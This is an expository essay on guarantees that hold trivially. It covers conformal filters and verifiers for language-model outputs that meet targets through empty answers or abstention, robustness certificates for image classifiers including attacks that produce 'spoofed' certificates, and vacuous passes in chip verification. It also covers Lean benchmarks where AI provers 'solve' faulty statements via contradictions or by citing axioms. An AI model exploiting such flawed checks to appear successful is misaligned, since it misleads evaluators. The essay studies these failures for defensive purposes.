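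Even these two measures can be high for useless answers. If someone asks where Lincoln was born and is told only that he was an American president, the answer is non-empty and contains no false claims. Chen and colleagues therefore added sufficient correctness, the share of outputs that contain enough correct information to work out the answer. They also measured how much useful content the filter itself removes. Since a filter cannot add information that the model left out, this measure, called conditional sufficient correctness, is the same share computed only among answers that were sufficient before filtering.

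Another of their experiments shows that a guarantee lost to a failed assumption can be restored by returning more empty answers. They replaced a quarter of the true claims in the test answers with plausible false ones but left the calibration answers unchanged, so exchangeability failed and factuality fell below the target. When they put the same share of false claims into the calibration answers, factuality returned to the target, but the non-empty rate dropped sharply. The scores did not distinguish the planted claims from true ones, so the threshold rose until it removed both.

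An earlier approach was to fix how much of the answer is kept and let the guaranteed probability vary. Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) observed in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* that filters with a fixed target probability remove too many claims to be useful. In one of their examples, GPT-3.5-Turbo answered a question about how often people need a shingles vaccine. A 90% guarantee required deleting nearly the whole answer, while a 63% guarantee kept almost all of it.

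Their method chooses the level separately for each question, to try to keep at least 70% of the claims, and reports that level to the user. The levels are calibrated, so among similar questions with a stated level of 70% to 80%, between 70% and 80% of the answers contain no false claim. In their medical experiments, the levels ranged from about 50% to 85%. A patient may not want to rely on an answer with a 63% chance of being free of errors, but can at least see that the guarantee is weak, which they couldn't see from an overall 90% guarantee that depends on empty answers.

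Cherian and colleagues also improved the score by learning how to combine four simpler ones. At a fixed 90% target, this raised the share of claims kept from 24% to 39%. A better score thus preserves more content under the same guarantee. *IntroConformal* (Atabuzzaman, Alexander and Thomas, 2026) reports the same effect for models that describe images. Its first score measured how much a model's internal representation of a claim changed between the middle and final layers. This separated true claims from false ones only modestly, so the filter often deleted everything. Its second score is the probability that the model answers "yes" when asked whether the claim is true. Using this score reduced the number of empty descriptions while still meeting the guarantee.

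Atabuzzaman and colleagues limit the average share of false claims per description to 17%, and count this share as zero when the filter deletes everything. They say this guarantees that at least 83% of the retained claims are factual on average. That does not follow, because if half the descriptions were empty, the other half could average 34% false claims and still meet the limit.

### A filter that kept most of the answer

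A strict filter can still keep most of a model's claims. In *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*, Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues (2025) filtered solutions to competition mathematics problems and reached 90% factuality while keeping close to 80% of the claims. At 85% factuality, they kept nearly 90% of them.

Mohri and Hashimoto's filter evaluates each claim separately, so it may delete the second step of a solution and leave a third step that depends on it. Rubin-Toles and colleagues use a stricter definition of success, which requires every step to follow from the steps before it, the question and accepted facts. A language model generates a graph of which steps depend on which, and when their filter removes a step, it also removes every step that depends on it.

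Researchers have pointed out that deleting all the claims in a randomly chosen share of answers is a trivial way to meet a conformal guarantee. In one of their experiments, 28% of the unfiltered solutions contained errors, so random deletion could keep only about 36% of the solutions (10% divided by 28%) and still meet a 90% correctness target. The real filter kept more than twice as much content, so its success came from telling good steps from bad ones.

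The solutions were also fairly good before filtering, so the filter had fewer errors to remove. Even though it kept most of the claims, it did not always keep the final answer. At the 90% target, 64% of the error-free outputs contained a correct final answer, and the rest were correct but left the solution unfinished.

### Certificates that a procedure rarely issues

If empty answers inflate the success rate, a natural remedy is to leave them out and guarantee the error rate among the answers given. Methods for selective prediction, in which a system may decline to answer, have long done this. But the procedure that is meant to issue the guarantee may then fail to issue one. *Certified by Abstention* (Balaji, 2026) studies this problem for verifiers, which score a language model's worked solutions by how likely they are to end in the right answer.

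An operator accepts the solutions that score above some threshold, and wants to know how often an accepted solution is wrong. To find out, the operator collects a calibration set of graded solutions and runs a procedure that either returns a threshold with a certificate or abstains. The certificate says that the error rate among accepted solutions is at most α. It may be wrong because the calibration set happened to be a lucky one, and δ is the permitted chance of this. A procedure is (α, δ)-valid if

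P(true error rate among accepted solutions ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ

where the probability is over calibration sets. When the procedure abstains, the operator accepts nothing, and the error rate counts as zero.

Abstaining can therefore never break the guarantee. A failure requires a certificate, which means that

P(issued) × P(wrong, given issued) = P(wrong) ≤ δ

and dividing by P(issued) gives

P(wrong, given issued) ≤ δ / P(issued).

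With δ = 10%, if a procedure issues a certificate half the time, up to 20% of its certificates can be wrong. If it issues one 10% of the time or less, they can all be wrong. Balaji's null procedure ignores the data, certifies every solution with probability 10%, and abstains otherwise. The procedure is valid by definition, but if the model's error rate is above α, every certificate it issues is wrong. Balaji calls this "validity by abstention".

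*ProbeID* (2026) gives a bound of the same form as α/c for filtered answers, with calibration sets in place of questions. It applies to a program that tests which of several software tools an AI agent needs and may decline to choose. The guarantee limits the chance of choosing a wrong tool to δ, but a program that rarely chooses could be wrong much more often when it does.

### Why the procedure abstains

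A threshold can be certified only if it accepts enough calibration solutions. Suppose it accepts m of them and all are correct. If the true error rate were α, the probability of this would be (1 − α)^m. This probability must be small to certify the threshold, since otherwise the absence of errors could easily be luck.

The standard procedure in Balaji's study tries up to 20 thresholds. Each one is another opportunity for a mistake, so the procedure divides δ by 20. At α = δ = 0.10, the requirement is

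0.9^m ≤ 0.10/20 = 0.005, so m ≥ ln(0.005)/ln(0.9) = 50.3.

The procedure therefore needs at least 51 accepted solutions, even if none are wrong. If 5% of them are wrong, half the permitted rate, it needs about 195. For α = 5%, it needs at least 104 with no errors. Balaji calls this error-free minimum the certification floor.

Labels are often scarce because an expert has to grade each solution. Balaji used between 67 and 158 calibration problems per model, about as many as people might grade by hand. Qwen3-8B was wrong on about 9% of problems and had 74 calibration problems. To certify an error rate no higher than the model's own, the verifier had to score 58 of the 74 solutions above the threshold, with none of the roughly seven wrong ones among them.

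Another method, conformal selection, compares the score of each new solution with the scores of the wrong solutions in the calibration set. With 25 wrong solutions and a 10% limit, it must accept at least 38.5% of the new solutions or none of them. A more accurate model produces fewer wrong solutions for comparison, which raises this minimum and makes the model's answers harder to certify. With Qwen3-8B, the minimum was larger than the whole test set, so the method could never accept any solutions.

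### What the certificates were worth

The full study covered seven open models with up to 8 billion parameters and about 37,000 solutions, most of them to grade-school mathematics problems. It compared five kinds of verifier, including one that used the probabilities the model had given to its own words and a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations. Balaji redrew the calibration and test sets 1,000 times for each combination.

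A target error rate is meaningful only if it is below the model's own error rate, since otherwise the operator could meet it by accepting every solution. Balaji set one target at three-quarters of the model's rate and examined 21 combinations of model and verifier. On average, the standard procedure issued a certificate in 10% of draws and accepted 5% of solutions. For 15 of the 21 combinations, it issued a certificate in at most 10% of draws, so all of those certificates could have been wrong without violating the guarantee.

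The test sets were too small to show whether an issued certificate was wrong. Balaji therefore simulated verifier scores from normal distributions, for which the true error rate at any threshold is known. Each setting used 20,000 simulated calibration sets. In the table, separation is the chance that a right solution scores higher than a wrong one.

| Model's error rate | Separation | Calibration problems | Target | Certificate issued | Wrong, all draws | Wrong, when issued |
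|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 82% | 154 | 12% | 55.8% | 0.14% | 0.3% |
| 16% | 71% | 154 | 12% | 11.2% | 0.18% | 1.6% |
| 9% | 66% | 153 | 7% | 1.9% | 0.27% | 15% |
| 16% | 71% | 154 | 8% | 0.5% | 0.26% | 52% |
| 22% | 76% | 78 | 11% | 0.4% | 0.25% | 69% |

The share of all draws that produced a wrong certificate was always below 0.3%, less than a thirtieth of what the guarantee allowed. But the share of issued certificates that were wrong ranged from 0.3% to 69%. In one further setting, the procedure issued only two certificates in 20,000 draws, and both were wrong.

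The certification floor helps to explain the 69%. For an 11% target, the floor is 46 error-free solutions out of 78, so the procedure must accept about 60% of all solutions. In this simulated population, the best-scoring 60% have a true error rate of about 11%, the same as the target. An average sample would contain about five errors among the 46, so only an unusually lucky sample produces a certificate. Whether that certificate is correct depends on whether the true error rate at the chosen threshold happens to be above or below 11%.

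This is also why most of the failures were mild. With a typical wrong certificate, the true error rate was 4% to 12% higher than the target in relative terms. An operator who expected an 11% error rate might get about 12%, which would matter little in most uses. The two certificates in the rarest setting were worse, with error rates 54% and 63% above the target.

A certificate that appears once in 250 draws will rarely mislead a single operator, who will almost always get no certificate. But if several hundred teams calibrate verifiers and only the successful ones publish, readers will mainly see certificates obtained by luck.

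### Issuing certificates more often

Balaji's improved procedure, FS-floor, needs less evidence because it does not divide δ by 20. It fixes a list of thresholds before looking at any calibration data and tests them from strictest to most lenient, each at the full δ of 10%. It stops at the first threshold that fails and returns the last one that passed. It can issue a wrong certificate only if it passes the first threshold on the list whose true error rate is too high, which has at most a 10% chance of happening. At α = 10%, the floor falls from 51 to 22.

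If testing began with the strictest thresholds, the procedure would stop at once because they accept too few solutions to pass. FS-floor therefore starts at a threshold expected to accept between one and four times as many solutions as the floor requires. Starting exactly at the floor would allow no errors in the first test. FS-floor chooses the starting point by simulation, without using the calibration data, so the choice doesn't affect the guarantee.

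With a target of three-quarters of the model's error rate, FS-floor raised the share of accepted solutions from 5% to 16% and the share of draws with a certificate from 10% to 28%. The number of combinations for which the guarantee does not constrain issued certificates fell from 15 to 4. FS-floor accepted more solutions than the standard procedure for all 21 combinations.

FS-floor doesn't always make an issued certificate more reliable. In the second row of the simulation table, it issued a certificate in 40% of draws instead of 11%, but about 10% of its certificates were wrong, up from 1.6%. In the fourth row, the share of wrong certificates fell from 52% to about 18%. FS-floor uses more of the permitted 10% error but spreads it over many more certificates, so the error rate among issued certificates is closer to the stated 10%.

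More labels also help if the verifier is good enough. In the simulation, for a model with a 16% error rate and a 12% target, a verifier with 76% separation obtained a certificate in most draws with about 200 calibration problems, and accepted half the solutions with about 500. A verifier with 66% separation accepted fewer than half even with 3,000 calibration problems.

Withholding certificates can also hide a broken assumption. In another experiment, Balaji compared up to 32 solutions per problem and kept only the one with the highest verifier score, as an operator might do to get better answers. This broke exchangeability, because the calibration solutions had not been selected the same way. For three of the four combinations that issued certificates often enough to measure, the error rate among accepted solutions rose to between 12% and 52% above the target. But the share of all draws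 in which the error rate exceeded the target was never more than 5.6%, because most draws produced no certificate. An operator who monitored only that share would have concluded that the guarantee still held.

Balaji recommends reporting both how often a procedure issues a certificate and what share of solutions it accepts. A guarantee can also include a minimum answer rate. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) presents a certificate that limits the error rate among accepted outputs and also guarantees, with the same overall confidence, that the system will accept at least a stated share of cases. A system that almost never answers cannot meet both conditions. There may still be too little data to certify any threshold, so users also need to know how often the procedure would have issued a certificate.

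## Robustness certificates that are correct while the label is wrong

Balaji's certificates concern the error rate over many answers. Researchers who study image classifiers use another kind, which applies to one input at a time. It is a response to adversarial examples, which are inputs that somebody has changed too slightly for people to notice but enough to change the classifier's output. Many defences against them worked only until somebody found a stronger attack. A robustness certificate rules out every attack up to a given size, including those nobody has thought of yet. It means that

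f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ within distance ε of x

where x is the input, f(x) is the label the classifier gives it, and ε is the certified radius. One common distance is the largest change to any single pixel. Another is the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixels.

A certificate guarantees that the label stays the same for every input within ε of x, but users want to know that the label is right. That also requires that the classifier labelled x correctly and that no input within ε of x belongs to a different class. In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) describe the standard use of certificates, which includes neither condition. If an input has a certificate, "we can safely use the prediction", and otherwise the system abstains.

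### Certifying without the true label

One way to get a certificate is to build a network whose output cannot change quickly, as Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, explain. The network gives each class a score and picks the class with the highest. Suppose that a change of size d in the image can change the list of scores by at most L × d, with both sizes measured in a straight line. Then the label cannot change within a radius of

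(highest score − second-highest score) / (√2 × L).

With scores of 5 and 3 and L = 1, the radius is 2/√2, or about 1.41. The formula doesn't include the true label, so a wrong prediction gets the same radius as a correct one with the same gap between scores.

Another method, randomized smoothing, adds random noise to many copies of the image and takes a majority vote among the classifier's answers. The radius grows as the vote becomes more one-sided. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe a null procedure for this method, a classifier that ignores the image and names the same class 75% of the time. Every image then gets a certificate with a radius of about 0.67 times the noise's standard deviation. If there are ten equally common classes, the majority vote is right for 10% of images.

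Real classifiers also certify wrong labels. In a test by Zargarbashi and colleagues, randomized smoothing certified 70% of ImageNet photographs at a radius of 0.14, but its accuracy was only 56%. So the classifier gave at least 14% of the photographs, or one in five of those certified, a wrong label that no alteration within that radius could change.

For this reason, researchers usually report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that a classifier both labels correctly and certifies at a given ε. The classifier that always predicts the same class scores only 10% on this measure.

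### When one digit turns into another

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) found this problem in a classifier with high certified accuracy. The classifier labels handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Another group had proved that its certified accuracy was at least 87% for ε = 0.4, where ε is the most that each pixel's brightness can change on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). This means that for at least 87% of the test images, the classifier gives the correct label and keeps giving it however the pixels change within that limit.

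That is a large change. At ε = 0.5, anyone could turn any image into the same uniform grey, so all images certified at that radius would have to share one label.

For each of 100 test images, Tramèr and colleagues searched for a similar image of a different digit, allowing for small rotations, shifts and changes of size. They then moved every pixel towards that image by up to 0.4. One of them also altered 50 images by hand, using an image editor that enforced the same kind of limit. Forty people labelled altered and unaltered digits. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the labellers agreed on a new digit, which happened for 37% of the automatic alterations and 88% of the handmade ones.

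The classifier still gave the original label to 96% of the automatically altered images. It agreed with the people on only about 60% of these images (the paper gives both 60% and 63%) and on 12% of the hand-altered ones, where random guessing among ten digits would agree about 10% of the time.

The proof was correct, and it implies most of these errors. If a certified 3 is changed into a 5 within the certified radius, the classifier must still label it a 3. Certificates covered 87% of the test images, and 88% of the 50 hand-altered images showed a new digit. If those 50 were typical of the test set, at least 75% of them (0.87 + 0.88 − 1) had both a certificate and a new digit, so the classifier had to mislabel them. A higher certified accuracy would have raised this minimum error rate.

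### Sensitivity and invariance errors

A sensitivity error occurs when an alteration changes the classifier's label but not the true class. In an invariance error, the true class changes and the classifier's label stays the same. A certificate for a correctly labelled input rules out sensitivity errors within ε, but not invariance errors. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* that a constant classifier is the extreme case. No alteration can change its label, so it makes an invariance error whenever an alteration changes the true class of an input it had labelled correctly.

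Training against sensitivity errors can cause invariance errors because it rewards a classifier for keeping the original label on every image within ε of the original. If some of those images show a different digit, the classifier learns to mislabel them.

Jacobsen and colleagues describe a classifier that first turns every pixel black or white, with the cut-off at 0.5. Most MNIST pixels are already close to 0 or 1, so a change of 0.4 rarely moves one across the cut-off, and the classifier is very robust. But if somebody adds dark grey strokes to a 1 so that people read it as a 4, the first step erases the strokes and the classifier still outputs 1.

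Tramèr and colleagues compared six models at ε = 0.3. The table's first column of figures shows how often each model kept the correct label under ordinary attacks, which are meant to cause sensitivity errors. The second shows how often the model's label matched the one people gave to images whose digit had changed. ABS and Binary-ABS are two versions of a model designed to resist several kinds of change.

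| Model | Correct under ordinary attacks | Agreement with people on changed digits |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0% | 33% |
| Designed for changes to a few pixels | 8% | 19% |
| ABS | 8% | 14% |
| Trained against changes of limited straight-line size | 1% | 5% |
| Binary-ABS | 77% | 0% |
| Trained against changes of up to 0.3 per pixel | 92% | 0% |

The two models that resisted ordinary attacks best never agreed with people about the changed digits. The second column is based on few images, because only 21 of the 100 automatic alterations at this ε clearly changed the digit. But when the researchers trained a series of similar models with ε between 0 and 0.4, agreement with people also fell as ε rose.

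An overly robust model can still do well on ordinary tests because MNIST images are so uniform. The digits are centred, straightened and almost purely black and white, so a model can predict their labels from features that mean little to people. For example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign of an 8 in MNIST, and it remains so when each pixel changes by up to 0.4.

Tramèr and colleagues tried to discourage models from using such features by rotating and shifting the training images slightly. The models then agreed with people more often, but those trained against large changes still did worse than a model with no defence.

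### Choosing the radius and the distance

The obvious remedy is a smaller ε, and recent work on photographs uses one. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) trained classifiers for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Certified accuracy was 64% for changes of up to 2/255 per pixel (about 0.008) and 35% for changes of up to 8/255 (about 0.03). Earlier research that Tramèr and colleagues cite found that changes of 25/255 can reliably mislead people about these photographs. Changes within De Palma's limits are therefore much less likely to alter what people see, and the certificates' main weakness is how little they cover.

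A certificate with a small radius doesn't cover larger changes, including many that people would hardly notice. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, then added random noise to the original photograph that changed it by the same Euclidean distance. The noise was imperceptible. A classifier should keep its label for the noisy photograph and change it for the pineapple, but a certificate whose radius covers one change also covers the other.

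A better distance would put the noisy goldfinch closer to the original than the pineapple is. Tramèr and colleagues define a distance as aligned with human judgement if every input is closer to all members of its own class than to any member of another class. They proved that constructing such a distance is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier.

To prove this, suppose someone has an aligned distance for digits. They can keep one labelled example of each digit, measure the distance from a new image to all ten, and give the image the label of the nearest example. Because the distance is aligned, the example of the correct digit is always the nearest, so this method never makes a mistake. Conversely, anyone with a perfect classifier can define an aligned distance by setting it to 0 between two images with the same label and to 1 between images with different labels.

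The lemma rules out an easy way to find a perfect distance, but a useful certificate requires only that no input within ε of the given input belongs to another class. An imperfect distance can meet this condition if ε is small. The lemma also does not rule out distances that match human judgement imperfectly but better than pixel differences do.

### Large radii for mislabelled images

The classifier may have already mislabelled the certified image, even when no alteration within the radius can change the image's true class. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, showed that an attacker can cause this. They altered images in ways that were large in straight-line distance but looked natural to people, such as smooth changes in brightness. These alterations moved an image well inside the region where the classifier gives a wrong label. The image then received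 a certificate because all the images near it had the same wrong label.

Ghiasi and colleagues call such certificates "spoofed", although they acknowledge each is technically correct. The original image lies outside the certified radius, so the certificate doesn't apply to the alteration the attacker made. In one of their examples, the mislabelled image had a certified radius of 0.24, compared with 0.13 for the original.

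A large radius does not prove that an image is genuine, though a small one may be a warning sign for some classifiers. On CIFAR-10, the altered images had larger radii on average than natural ones at all four noise levels the researchers tried, for example 0.65 against 0.47. On ImageNet, the averages were almost equal at the lowest noise level (0.31 and 0.30), and the altered images had clearly smaller radii at the other two (0.38 against 0.61, and 0.64 against 1.04).

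### What a certificate is worth to its user

Cullen and colleagues argue that certification does not yet make models secure. The certified radius is a lower limit on the distance to the nearest adversarial example, as researchers often describe it, only if the model's label is correct. Researchers know the true labels in a test, but the operator of a deployed system does not, and the nearest image with a different label may be the genuine one that an attacker started from. Cullen and colleagues warn that operators who trust the word "guarantee" may neglect other precautions, and call the result "security theater".

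Defenders of certification can reply that certificates were never meant to show that the label is right. Brau and colleagues state that a certificate shows a prediction to be stable, not correct. Certifying correctness would require access to the true label when the classifier is in use, and they say no current method comes close to this. They recommend certified accuracy as the overall measure because it counts only inputs that the classifier labels correctly.

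This reply is right about the definition but addresses only part of the problem. Certified accuracy exposes a constant classifier, and it doesn't count the mislabelled fifth of the certified ImageNet photographs as successes. But it is an average over test inputs, so an operator can't use it to tell whether a particular certified input has the right label. It also requires the label to be correct only at the original input. The digit classifier had a certified accuracy of 87%, yet people disagreed with its labels for most of the hand-altered images.

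A certificate is useful to the operator if the attacker is known to stay within ε. If the operator receives an altered image and the classifier certifies it, the original is within ε of it, so the classifier would have given the original the same label. Any error is therefore one the classifier would have made without the attack. Cullen and colleagues accept this, but point out that real attackers need not stay within ε, or even measure distance the same way.

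The choice of distance measure can greatly affect how much change a certificate covers. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, has 150,528 values. An attacker who changes them all equally reaches a straight-line radius of 0.14, as in the ImageNet test above, after changing each by 0.14/√150,528, or about 0.0004. This is less than a tenth of one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels.

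Cullen and colleagues also claim that the absence of a certificate is the only reliable information a user can act on. De Palma's results count against this. One model that De Palma used as a teacher for the certified classifiers withstood a strong set of attacks on 73% of CIFAR-10 images, yet the verifier could certify only 1.2% of a sample. Surviving known attacks doesn't prove that a model is robust, but for a model like this, a missing certificate is weak evidence that an image is easy to attack.

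One could also reply that partial protection is better than none, and that the technical readers of this research know its limits. Cullen and colleagues answer that certificates may eventually reach people who don't know those limits. They offer no data on how users read certificates, so their claim about false confidence is plausible but not established, and they call for research on it.

Researchers state limits of this kind for recent methods. De Palma writes that high certified accuracy at one radius does not generally guarantee robustness to other kinds of change, or to the same changes when the inputs are very unlike the test data. The verifier in that study may also take up to ten minutes per image, which is too slow to certify each input in a real-time system, so users would have only the average from the tests. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in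 Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) covers only changes within a limited straight-line distance, and leaves other measures of distance, and large changes that still look natural, as open problems.

Zargarbashi and colleagues reduce the computation needed for certificates by weakening the guarantee. Randomized smoothing needs about 2,000 runs of the model per image in their tests, so they replace the certificate with a check that needs only one. They calibrate the check so that, in at most 5% of cases on average, it approves an image whose label an attacker has changed. They note that the guarantee doesn't hold for any particular input or class. Rejected images count as successes, as empty answers did for language models. The check approved 56% of images, so the guarantee would allow about 9% of approved images (5% divided by 56%) to have changed labels. A label counts as changed if it differs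 from the one the classifier gave the unaltered image, whether or not that original label was correct.

### A certifier with faulty code

In all these examples the certificate was true, or held at its stated rate. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) reports false certificates from a published program that certifies labels using the gap between the two highest scores and the constant L. For networks with very small weights, a bug could make the program calculate far too small a value of L, which made the certified radius far too large.

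To demonstrate this, Tobler and colleagues trained an MNIST classifier with no special robustness and rescaled the weights in its last two layers. The rescaling made no real difference to how easily the classifier's output could change, but the program reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at a Euclidean radius of 1.58. They then found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the certified test images.

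They also found that the program certified any input whose scores were all equal, and that rounding errors could reduce L to zero. Even without bugs, the program's method of estimating L was unsafe. Brau and colleagues explain that it approaches the true value from below, so stopping early gives too small an L and too large a radius.

Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language that lets a computer check a proof that the code meets its specification. Their certifier uses exact fractions to avoid rounding errors in its own calculations, though they acknowledge some rounding problems remain elsewhere. It also calculates an upper limit on L, so any error makes the radius too small rather than too large.

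A tester can prove a certificate false by finding one image within the radius that changes the classifier's label, and can search for it without knowing any true labels. That search would never have exposed the problem with the altered digits, because the classifier's label stayed the same, as guaranteed. Tramèr and colleagues found the problem by asking people what the images showed. A flawless certifier would not have helped either, because its specification also requires only that the classifier's label stay the same.

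## Proofs that hold because their premises are impossible

A computer can check every step of a proof, but it can't check whether the proven statement is the one its users meant. A robustness certificate's specification, for instance, leaves out the true label. Even a statement that mentions everything its users care about can be true only because its premises never hold.

Chip designers had run into this problem by the 1990s. Before they manufacture a chip, they describe it as a system with a finite number of states. A program called a model checker then tests whether every possible run of the system meets a requirement. A typical requirement is that every request, such as a processor's request to use shared memory, is eventually granted. If a mistake in the description stops requests from ever reaching the chip, the requirement holds because there are no requests to grant.

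Armoni, Fix and colleagues, in *Enhanced Vacuity Detection in Linear Temporal Logic*, explain why designers can easily miss a vacuous pass. When a requirement fails, the model checker shows designers a run that violates it, which they can study. When the requirement holds, most model checkers show nothing further, so a vacuous pass looks like any other.

In 1997, Beer and colleagues at IBM's research laboratory in Haifa reported that typically 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design. Every vacuous pass pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification, or the assumptions about the chip's surroundings. The 20% figure summarizes several years of practice rather than a controlled count, and it applies to first runs, before designers have corrected their early mistakes.

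### Replacing part of the requirement

Beer and colleagues also gave a general definition. A system M satisfies a requirement φ vacuously if φ is true in M and has some part ψ that does not affect its truth there, which means that

M satisfies φ[ψ ← ψ′] for every formula ψ′

where φ[ψ ← ψ′] is the requirement with ψ′ in place of ψ. Nobody can try every possible formula, but Orna Kupferman and Moshe Vardi later showed that one replacement is enough if the part plays only one role in the requirement.

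The request requirement is that, at every moment, either there is no request or a grant comes later. Extra grants can only make this easier to satisfy and extra requests can only make it harder, so the hardest replacement for "grant" is "false" and the hardest for "request" is "true". If the requirement still holds under the hardest replacement for a term, it holds under every other replacement for that term.

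| Replacement | New requirement | A chip that meets it |
|---|---|---|
| "grant" becomes "false" | No request ever arrives | One whose request line is disconnected |
| "request" becomes "true" | There is always another grant to come | One that issues grants in rotation, whether or not anyone asks |

The first chip has an obvious fault, but the second may work as its designers intended, since giving each device a regular turn is a reasonable way to share memory. Its pass is still vacuous by the definition, because it is not evidence of how the chip responds to requests.

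Researchers have also disagreed about what it means for part of a requirement to have no effect. One test is to replace the part with "true" and then with "false", and check that the requirement holds both times. This test can be unreliable when the part appears both as a condition and as a conclusion. Suppose a device has one lamp, which is always on, and the requirement is that if the lamp is on at the start, it is on at the next step. Replacing "the lamp is on" with "true" or "false" in both places leaves the requirement true, but replacing it with a statement that is true at the start and false at the next step makes the requirement fail.

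Under Beer and colleagues' definition, this pass is also vacuous, because no formula about such a simple device changes its truth value from one step to the next. If engineers add a second, unrelated lamp that blinks, the formula "the second lamp is on" can be true at the start and false at the next step. Substituting it for the original part makes the requirement fail, so the pass is no longer vacuous, even though nothing about the first lamp has changed.

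Armoni and colleagues objected to a definition whose result depends on unrelated features of the design. They proposed letting the truth of the tested part of the requirement vary freely from step to step along each run. Under their definition, the lamp affects the requirement whether or not there is a second lamp, and a model checker can test this efficiently. They rejected a third definition, which lets the truth of the part vary only between states of the system, because it classifies requirements as vacuous too easily and is much harder to compute. All three definitions give the same result when the part plays only one role in the requirement, so the choice between them does not matter for the chip that never receives a request.

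### A minimal period of zero

Mathematicians face the same problem when they write theorems in Lean, a language in which a small program called the kernel checks every proof. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) examined five collections of Lean problems used to measure how well AI models prove theorems. One collection, CombiBench, contained a faulty version of a problem from the 2011 International Mathematical Olympiad shortlist.

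The problem is about a repeating infinite word made up of the letters a and b. Its minimal period N is the smallest number of letters after which it repeats. For example, …abaabaaba… repeats every 3, 6 and 9 letters, and its minimal period is 3. A finite word U is called ubiquitous if Ua, Ub, aU and bU all appear in the infinite word. The task is to prove that there are at least n ubiquitous words, assuming that N is greater than 2ⁿ for some positive whole number n.

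An early Lean version expressed the minimal period with two hypotheses:

1. Shifting the infinite word by N letters leaves it unchanged.
2. For every natural number N′ smaller than N, shifting the word by N′ letters changes it.

Natural numbers in Lean start at 0. Since n is at least 1, N is greater than 2, so the second hypothesis covers N′ = 0. In that case it implies that shifting the word by zero letters changes it, which is impossible for any word.

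In logic, every statement follows from a contradiction. Ammanamanchi and colleagues print a short model-generated proof that derives the contradiction and then concludes that there are n ubiquitous words, without any reasoning about such words. The same lines would also prove that there are none. Lean correctly accepted the proof, because the theorem was true as written. Requiring N′ to be greater than 0 fixes the mistake, which no longer appears in later versions of CombiBench.

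Another of their examples is an inequality about increasing positive numbers a₁ < a₂ < … < aₙ. The original problem uses the common convention that aₙ₊₁ means a₁, so the formula wraps around. The Lean version instead has n + 1 numbers and assumes both that each is greater than the one before and that the last equals the first.

To find such defects at scale, Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote programs that scan Lean statements for known hazards. One program, for example, looks for contradictory hypotheses by trying to prove that they cannot all hold. The researchers ran the programs on 13 versions of the five collections, 10,318 problems in total, and obtained 4,833 findings. Most were warnings, such as a division where the program could not rule out a zero divisor.

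Of the findings, 398 had a machine-checkable certificate that something was wrong. Half of these (199) were axioms in the ProverBench collection. Lean accepts an axiom without proof, so a model can "solve" such a problem by citing it. Another 79 were counterexamples, which prove a statement false. The study doesn't separately count theorems with contradictory hypotheses, and it may count a defect several times because some versions are copies of others. The totals therefore show that faulty statements are common in these collections, but not how many are vacuous.

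Faulty statements can also make AI models look worse than they are. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested two models on 20 problems whose Lean statements were impossible to prove, and neither model solved any. After they corrected the statements, one model solved three and the other two. Other defects make problems easier, so the two effects can partly cancel, and a collection with many faulty problems can still produce a plausible overall score.

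### The wrong version of an open problem

An AI system can also prove a misstated version of a problem that mathematicians have not solved. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe a case that Alexeev reported in December 2025. Harmonic's theorem-proving system, Aristotle, worked on its own to resolve Problem 124, one of the mathematician Paul Erdős's open problems. But the version it proved was weaker than the one Erdős had intended, and nobody had noticed until Aristotle found a trivial proof.

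This work on the Erdős problems also exposed a missing hypothesis in the formal version of Problem 56. The formal statement of Problem 480 mistakenly required m ≠ 0 instead of n ≠ 0.

A misstatement can make a theorem too easy without making its premises contradictory, as in Problem 124. A textbook exercise in ProofNet, another of the five collections, has the same kind of fault. The exercise is to prove that every group with 312 elements has a normal Sylow p-subgroup for some prime p that divides 312. The Lean version allows p to be any number, and p = 1 works trivially. In both cases, the proof was correct but did not solve the original problem.

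### Does the proof depend on its conclusion?

An unexpectedly easy proof is a warning that the statement may be wrong. Mei and Douglas (*Beyond LLM Judge*, 2026) used this idea in a set of automatic checks. They are using AI agents to help translate the Digital Library of Mathematical Functions, a reference work from the US standards agency NIST, into Lean.

One check tries simple proof methods, such as unfolding definitions or applying standard simplifications. If these are enough to prove a statement, it may have little content. Another check takes a finished proof, replaces the theorem's conclusion with an opaque statement (a name without a definition), and runs the proof again. An ordinary proof then fails, because its steps lead to the original conclusion and nothing is known about the new one. If Lean still accepts the proof, the proof did not depend on the conclusion, most likely because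 the hypotheses are contradictory.

The CombiBench proof, for example, derives a contradiction and then uses the rule that anything follows from a contradiction, so it would work equally well for the opaque statement. The test resembles replacing "grant" with "false" in the chip's requirement, except that it examines one proof rather than the theorem itself.

Mei and Douglas developed the check after finding a faulty theorem about the Fresnel integral C(z), a function used in optics. According to the library, C(z) has infinitely many zeros x + iy with x and y both positive. The library arranges them in order of increasing absolute value and gives approximate formulas for x and y when the zeros are large. The Lean version assumed a sequence with two properties:

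- it includes every zero for which x and y are both positive
- the real part, x, increases from each zero to the next.

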